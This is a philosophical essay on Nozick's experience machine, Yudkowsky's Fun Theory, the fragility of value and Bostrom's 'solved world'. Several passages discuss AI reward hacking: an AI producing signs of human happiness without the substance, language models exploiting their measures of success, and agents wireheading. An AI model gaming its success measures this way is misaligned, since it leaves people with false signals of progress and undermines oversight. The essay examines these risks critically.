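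*Free to Optimize* makes a point similar to Nozick's remark that we want to live our lives ourselves, but the point applies outside the tank as well. Yudkowsky objects to a future in which more powerful beings choreograph people's lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to plan. Suppose a benevolent AI arranged for you to meet the right friends, find the right job and succeed at it. You would still be in contact with reality, since the friends and the job would be real, but you would have little part in directing your own life. Yudkowsky suggests instead a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, where the designers choose the rules well at the start and then leave individual lives alone.

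Other posts raise problems that Nozick's three reasons don't cover. *Complex Novelty* opens with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software gives him a new vocation at random intervals. His previous one was mathematics, and he proved important new results. Those achievements were real, so the problem with Peer's life can't be that he only seems to achieve things. According to Fun Theory, experiences should teach people something new, and people should grow smarter at a pace that lets them make sense of what they have learned. Making more table legs is unlikely to do this for Peer.

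*Emotional Involvement* adds that a life should not consist of disconnected episodes without lasting consequences, however good each one is. A user of Nozick's machine, who chooses a new programme every two years, could end up with such a life, but so could someone who plays one excellent video game after another. *Interpersonal Entanglement* concerns other people, whom Nozick's reasons leave out. Yudkowsky thinks that dealing with other minds is one of the most complex parts of life, and that sympathy makes it different from operating a machine. He therefore warns against offering people artificially perfect romantic partners.

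Nozick's third reason, the wish for a reality deeper than anything people have made, has no real counterpart in these posts, since Fun Theory is advice for people designing a world.

*Devil's Offers* asks whether anyone should be offering the machine at all. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a completely realistic virtual world that is always available, so a single failure of willpower in a lifetime could be enough to lose someone to it. He thinks that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to unlock. But he doesn't call for a simple ban, because protecting people who are capable of building such things themselves may be too much interference.

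This worry is in tension with the idea that people would refuse the machine. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the streets would be deserted if the machine existed and were easy to obtain. Yudkowsky could reply that giving in to temptation is a poor guide to what someone values. That reply is reasonable for an addict, but less convincing for a committed hedonist who has thought about the machine for years and wants to enter it.

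### Is value really fragile?

Someone who agrees with all of Fun Theory could still doubt that a future missing one of its ingredients would be worth almost nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines this fragility claim in *An even deeper atheism*. He says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for it is *extremal Goodhart*, a form of Goodhart's law in which a measure stops tracking its target when someone pushes it to an extreme.

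Let U be a correct measure of value and V a slightly wrong one. In familiar situations they rise and fall together. But a very powerful AI would search a much larger range of possible arrangements of matter, and across that range U and V may be uncorrelated. If so, the arrangement with the highest V would have an expected U no higher than that of a random arrangement, which is worth very little.

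Pleasure is a plausible example. Someone who wants to make people happier will usually help them find friends, health and interesting work, but someone with complete control over matter would have more efficient methods. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that utilitarianism taken far enough would have us "tile the universe with rats on heroin". Carlsmith doesn't consider the general argument airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

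Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of error. She says you could also call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But models trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps an AI that learned human values from examples would also get the main features right.

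Grace's comparison gives no reassurance about an AI programmed to maximize pleasure, since its designers have left out other values on purpose. Training may also produce this error by accident. Commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder (2026) argues that people's taste for sucralose and for sex with contraception was predictable, because in each case a mechanism that evolved to detect a useful achievement responds to something new that closely resembles it. An AI trained on signs that people are happy or successful could similarly produce the signs without the success, much like the mind that becomes its own experience machine.

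Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument proves too much. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures would be about as worthless as a universe full of paperclips, the usual example of what an AI with a pointless goal might produce. Extremal Goodhart could even divide hedonists, if they had slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and each regarded the others' universe as wasted. People might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

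Yudkowsky says he is "no fan of experience machines" but would still give up a lot to get a universe of bliss instead of one of paperclips. Nozick's thought experiment gives no reason to disagree, because people who refuse to plug in are judging the machine worse than an ordinary life, and they can do that without thinking that its user might as well be dead. This makes his 2007 claim that *full* value needs both a discovery and someone to enjoy it easier to defend than his 2009 claim that losing one component can leave almost no value.

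Carlsmith also points out that these scenarios give one agent control of everything and have it optimize as hard as it can. People have never had exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one person from remaking the world. He warns that this is only limited reassurance if AI upsets that balance, or if many AIs share power and none cares about people.

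### Would an intelligent AI value discovery anyway?

Another objection is that a superintelligent AI would never settle for false feelings or endless repetition. Curiosity and accurate beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, so any sufficiently intelligent agent might come to value them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a capable agent must investigate things it doesn't understand, but deny that it must enjoy doing so or value knowledge for its own sake.

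Such an agent could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, known as the *value of information*. It could also allow for surprises, for example by always investigating strange noises and by checking discoloured patches of ground when that takes little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding a feeling of delight to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them when you need to get in or out, and the drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries.

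They make a similar argument about novelty. Suppose an AI's goal is to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying different cheesecakes, never exactly the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake and eat that until the end of time. Despite its thorough exploration, it would end up like the mind without boredom in *Value is Fragile*.

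Accurate beliefs are useful, but that doesn't protect people either. A pleasure-maximizing AI would need to know a great deal about brains and power supplies, while the people in its machines could believe anything.

*Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay on ways that AI could end badly, is more optimistic about what working AI agents will be like. Models that generate text or video can get stuck in loops, because each repetition makes another more likely. Useful agents will therefore need a way to break out, and the essay suggests that human boredom may serve the same purpose over longer periods. It also argues that agents must learn not to cheat themselves on small tasks if they are to complete long plans. It estimates about a 90% chance that AI successors would have a valuable form of boredom, and about an 80% chance that a generalist agent would avoid wireheading.

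These are the guesses of one writer, who admits that current efforts to stop language models from exploiting their measures of success aren't going very well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. But they doubt that the result would resemble human curiosity, and think an AI might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. A mechanism that stops an agent from repeating itself could fall well short of the standard in *Complex Novelty*, since an agent can avoid loops without learning anything worthwhile.

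Yudkowsky's idea of a good future has changed little. In an interview quoted in *Varieties of Doom*, he describes it as "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". But in 2007 he was arguing with people who would give an AI the wrong goal. He and Soares now argue that developers racing to build smarter systems are very unlikely to end up with an AI that has the values they intended. If they are right, a universe of blissful people in tanks is unlikely, because an AI would have to care about human pleasure to produce it.

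## Would life in Bostrom's solved world be life in an experience machine?

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very unlikely. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. In the later book, he asks what people would live for if it went right. He calls such a future a *solved world*, meaning that technology and good governance have removed all practical problems.

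A solved world need not satisfy every wish. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth could satisfy both. But neither could earn a longer yacht by working, because AI would do almost any job better and more cheaply.

Two features of this world threaten people's sense of purpose. In the *post-instrumental condition*, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Under *plasticity*, people can alter human bodies, minds and feelings at will. Suppose someone cycles to work, which also keeps her fit and improves her mood. In a post-instrumental world she has no job to go to, and a machine can take her anywhere else faster. She might still ride to keep fit, but plasticity removes that reason too. Hammerton's (2024) academic review of the book, also titled *Deep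 Utopia*, reports Bostrom's example of nanobots that condition people's bodies while they sleep. A small change to her brain could improve her mood. She may as well stop riding unless she values cycling for its own sake.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy leisure could largely deal with it. He is more worried about "deep redundancy", the loss of reasons to do things for oneself or one's family. This might extend even to raising a child. Cuthbertson's article in The Independent, *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could be a perfect substitute for a parent, so that you would be slightly harming your child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

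### Five defences

Bostrom responds with a series of five defences, each of which adds something to life in a solved world. These additions differ a good deal in how far an experience machine could also provide them.

The first good in Bostrom's solved world is pleasure, which people could have intensely and for as long as they liked, through drugs or direct changes to the brain. An experience machine could supply all of this pleasure. Bostrom told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important single thing, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried some.

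The second defence is the texture of experience, which is whatever a person is aware of besides the pleasure itself. Someone might take pleasure in a painting or in understanding a scientific theory. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes people whose brains have acquired the discernment of a great literary critic and who spend eternity reading great books.

Bostrom accepts that a reader might run out of interesting things to find in Shakespeare after a few decades. But he thinks some pleasures are renewable, and that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. His example is a fair reply to the view that all enjoyment depends on novelty, though a life spent only drinking tea would not meet Yudkowsky's demand that people keep learning.

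A machine could produce the sights and feelings that this second defence appeals to, but not necessarily the understanding. Carlsmith imagines a mathematician in an experience machine who thinks she is proving one theorem after another, when the theorems are in fact gibberish and the machine makes her find them convincing.

The next item is activity that people value for its own sake, such as cycling for someone who likes to cycle. Nozick's original machine can't supply this, since its user only has the experience of doing things. A machine that responded to its user's choices could supply some of it, such as solving chess problems, which takes the same thought on a virtual board as on a wooden one.

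The fourth defence is *artificial purpose*, which means setting oneself a goal to have something to pursue. Bostrom's example is golf. The golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole using a golf club, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve it. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that they must reach without help from AI. Alexander points out that climbers already set themselves goals with this kind of restriction, since a helicopter could take them up Everest.

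Artificial purpose does not require other people, since someone alone in a responsive machine could play virtual golf, but the player must be able to fail. Carlsmith describes a political activist whose machine has to adjust the simulation to make her naive strategies appear to work. She has a goal and believes she is achieving it, but she would seem to succeed whatever she did.

Only the last defence, social and cultural entanglement, depends on other people from the start. Cuthbertson's examples are caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. An AI could make a better scarf, but it couldn't make one that you had knitted. Alexander adds religious observance, since nobody can send a robot to fast on Yom Kippur in their place. Alexander also gives the case of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do.

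A person alone in Nozick's tank could feel that she had given the scarf or honoured her grandmother. But nobody would have received the scarf, and the grandmother might never have existed. This defence also gives parents a partial answer to the perfect AI substitute. A child may want to be with this particular father, which no substitute can provide, however skilled. The answer is only partial because he might still be worse for the child in other ways.

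### Bostrom on Nozick's machine

*Deep Utopia* also discusses the experience machine directly. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a commercial condensation of the book, Bostrom's reasons for staying out include genuine relationships, true beliefs, and feelings that fit the facts. He then asks whether the machine could deliver what Nozick promised. The right sights and sounds might not be enough, since a person might lack the abilities needed to have the experience, and a sudden change to their brain could threaten their identity. Experiences of effort are also difficult to produce. If a surgeon implanted the sensations of skiing in a passive patient, some part of actively skiing would be missing.

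Companions raise a moral problem. A brief conversation is easy to fake, but simulating a long, close friendship may require creating a being whose interests matter as much as the user's. Suppose the user wants a hug and the simulated friend doesn't want to give one. If it would be wrong to force the friend, the machine can't provide the experience. Shortform garbles some details of this discussion, including by expanding the same abbreviation in two different ways, but the difficulty is clear. Nozick stipulated that the machine could give any experience you desired. If Bostrom is right, the user may share the machine with other people it had to create to do so.

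In an interview some years before the book, Bostrom suggested that people who refuse the machine may care less about reality itself than about continuing their projects and relationships. If so, a solved world threatens part of what they wanted to protect, even if they never enter a machine. Their relationships could survive, but many of their projects would become pointless.

In this respect the solved world is closer to Nozick's transformation and result machines than to his experience machine, although neither Hammerton nor Alexander makes the comparison. An AI that achieves whatever people want resembles the result machine, and plasticity gives everyone the powers of the transformation machine. Nozick's complaint that these machines live our lives for us therefore applies here too.

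The result machine at least produces the result that its user would have produced. In a solved world, AI would do better than any person could, so what happens would depend even less on people's abilities. Bostrom can reply that people may refuse the help, as golfers do. But refusing is harder when others accept. Alexander argues that if everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win, and that sporting talent would mostly consist of exploiting the definition of an unfair advantage.

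### Three possible futures

Carlsmith uses four questions to separate the ways a person can lose contact with reality: whether they are alone in the simulated world, how wrong they are about that world, how wrong they are about the real one, and whether they know they are in a simulation. The answers distinguish three futures that successful AI might lead to.

| Question | Solitary deceived bliss | Shared simulation, entered knowingly | Unsimulated world run by machines |
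|---|---|---|---|
| Are you alone? | Yes | No | No |
| How wrong are you about the simulated world? | Possibly very wrong | No more than people are about ours | There isn't one |
| How wrong are you about the real world? | Almost completely | You can be well informed | You can be well informed |
| Do you know you are inside? | No | Yes | You are not inside |

The best-known defence of the second future is in David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022). Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that virtual objects are real things made of computation. Someone in a virtual kitchen can therefore be right that there is milk in the fridge, because the belief is about virtual milk. Like Crisp, he thinks people can lead good lives in virtual worlds where they make real choices, whereas Nozick's machine runs a programme fixed in advance.

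Chalmers's argument does little to defend the first future, because a machine can also deceive its user about the virtual world. Carlsmith imagines a physicist who spends her life working out the laws of her simulated universe. The machine gives her reports of eclipses that the simulation's physics would never have caused, and makes her misread even those. Her theory is false of the virtual world as well as the real one, so it doesn't help to interpret her words as referring to virtual things.

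One reply to Chalmers is that virtual work has little effect outside the simulation. In the same early interview, Bostrom compared growing peanuts in Peru with having the experience of growing them while in a tank. The real farmer helps feed people around the world, which the simulated one doesn't. This is a serious objection to living in a simulation today, but it would be much weaker in a solved world, where machines could grow all the peanuts anyone wanted. The real farmer would then be farming for the love of it, and could do much the same in a shared simulation. That makes Nozick's objection to a shared illusion harder to explain.

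A solved world also weakens a common reason for refusing the solitary machine, which is that we have responsibilities to others. Weijers had to tell survey respondents to ignore these responsibilities, but people in a solved world would have far fewer of them. A friend of Carlsmith's says he would happily plug in if the world's problems were solved. Carlsmith would miss him but would be glad for him to have the chance, because the friend has worked hard to help others and wants this for himself.

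Other people would still have reason to stay out. Carlsmith compares them to someone who wants to learn the history of Rome and turns down a more entertaining false version, along with a button that would make them believe it. This person wants to know what happened in Rome and doesn't need to show that knowing it will make their life go better.

The third future does well on all four questions, but the loss of purpose that worries Bostrom remains. Carlsmith deliberately leaves autonomy aside, so his questions don't cover whether anything depends on what you do. In this case contact with reality makes the problem worse, because a novelist in a solved world may know that an AI could quickly write a better book than her next one, while a novelist in Nozick's tank may falsely believe that readers are waiting for hers.

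### Meaning without being needed

According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, as Hammerton reports him, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces something of value. Nobody could meet that condition if human effort were entirely redundant, so on his theory this redundancy would be a serious loss. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that already exist, which people in a solved world would have better opportunities to do.

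He then proposes his own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that involves the whole person and rests on reasons from beyond their ordinary life. The purpose can be devotion to something and need not produce anything. Shortform mentions his example of seeing God face to face, which believers regard as supremely meaningful because it involves knowing a fundamental truth and being perfectly oriented towards the highest good.

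This defence of passive lives does not extend to life in the tank. Carlsmith gives the example of a holy woman whose visions of God are really images that the machine has taken at random from her memory. She may be as devout and happy as someone who has seen God, but she has not learned a fundamental truth, and what she adores isn't there. Bostrom's account allows people to do without being needed, but in cases like this they still have to be right about what they love.

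Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in utopia, but that he doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. He suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, but nobody can tell whether they would without knowing how much each is worth. The experience machine raises the same problem, because someone who values both pleasure and contact with reality needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

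Alexander notes that technology could supply the *feeling* of meaning as easily as pleasure. People already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and a plastic world could produce such experiences on demand. The danger is therefore that people might mistakenly feel that their lives were full of meaning, rather than that they would feel bored or empty.

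He reads Bostrom's defences as answers to increasingly strict rules against cheating, and finds some of the later ones gimmicky. In one, a person promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend someone to save. He also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift a year later, and the title would go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions. That would spoil the suspense for spectators, but it would matter less to the people taking part, many of whom already enter marathons knowing that they won't win and roughly how long they will take. Religion faces a similar threat if superintelligence discovers which faith, if any, is true, because going to church might then feel like a bureaucratic duty.

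*Book review*, an online review from April 2024, objects that Bostrom tries too hard to satisfy the values of his own culture. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose, a point the reviewer finds more persuasive than his main arguments. In a plastic world, people who missed having a purpose could have that longing removed. The reviewer says Bostrom expects this kind of engineering to be possible but is more interested in whether the result would count as utopia. Removing the longing would, like the experience machine, change how people feel about their situation without changing the situation, but it wouldn't have to give them false beliefs.

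The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues that the solved world leaves out something more basic, namely work. He holds that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically connected to work, which has traditionally been a way for people to realize themselves. *Book review* reports Bostrom's partial answer, that children and retired people don't work for a living and nobody thinks this is a failure. If "work" means a job, those examples count against Agatonović. If it means any effort through which people develop themselves, many retired people still do a lot of it, and the dispute is then about whether the effort has to be needed.

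Bostrom told Greenberg that his book isn't trying to sell utopia, and that living well in a solved world might mean giving up some values or fundamentally rethinking them. For people who need real danger, he briefly suggests zones without the usual technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if a climber dying in the crevasse regrets the choice and calls for help.

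Alexander then wonders whether people who wanted struggle and passion might enter an experience machine after all. They could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of their previous lives. This would be a temporary break from utopia, and so a smaller commitment than Nozick's, but it again raises the problem of simulated companions. If Napoleon's soldiers are conscious, other people have to fight and die for someone's holiday. If they are not, the person living as Napoleon spends the century alone.
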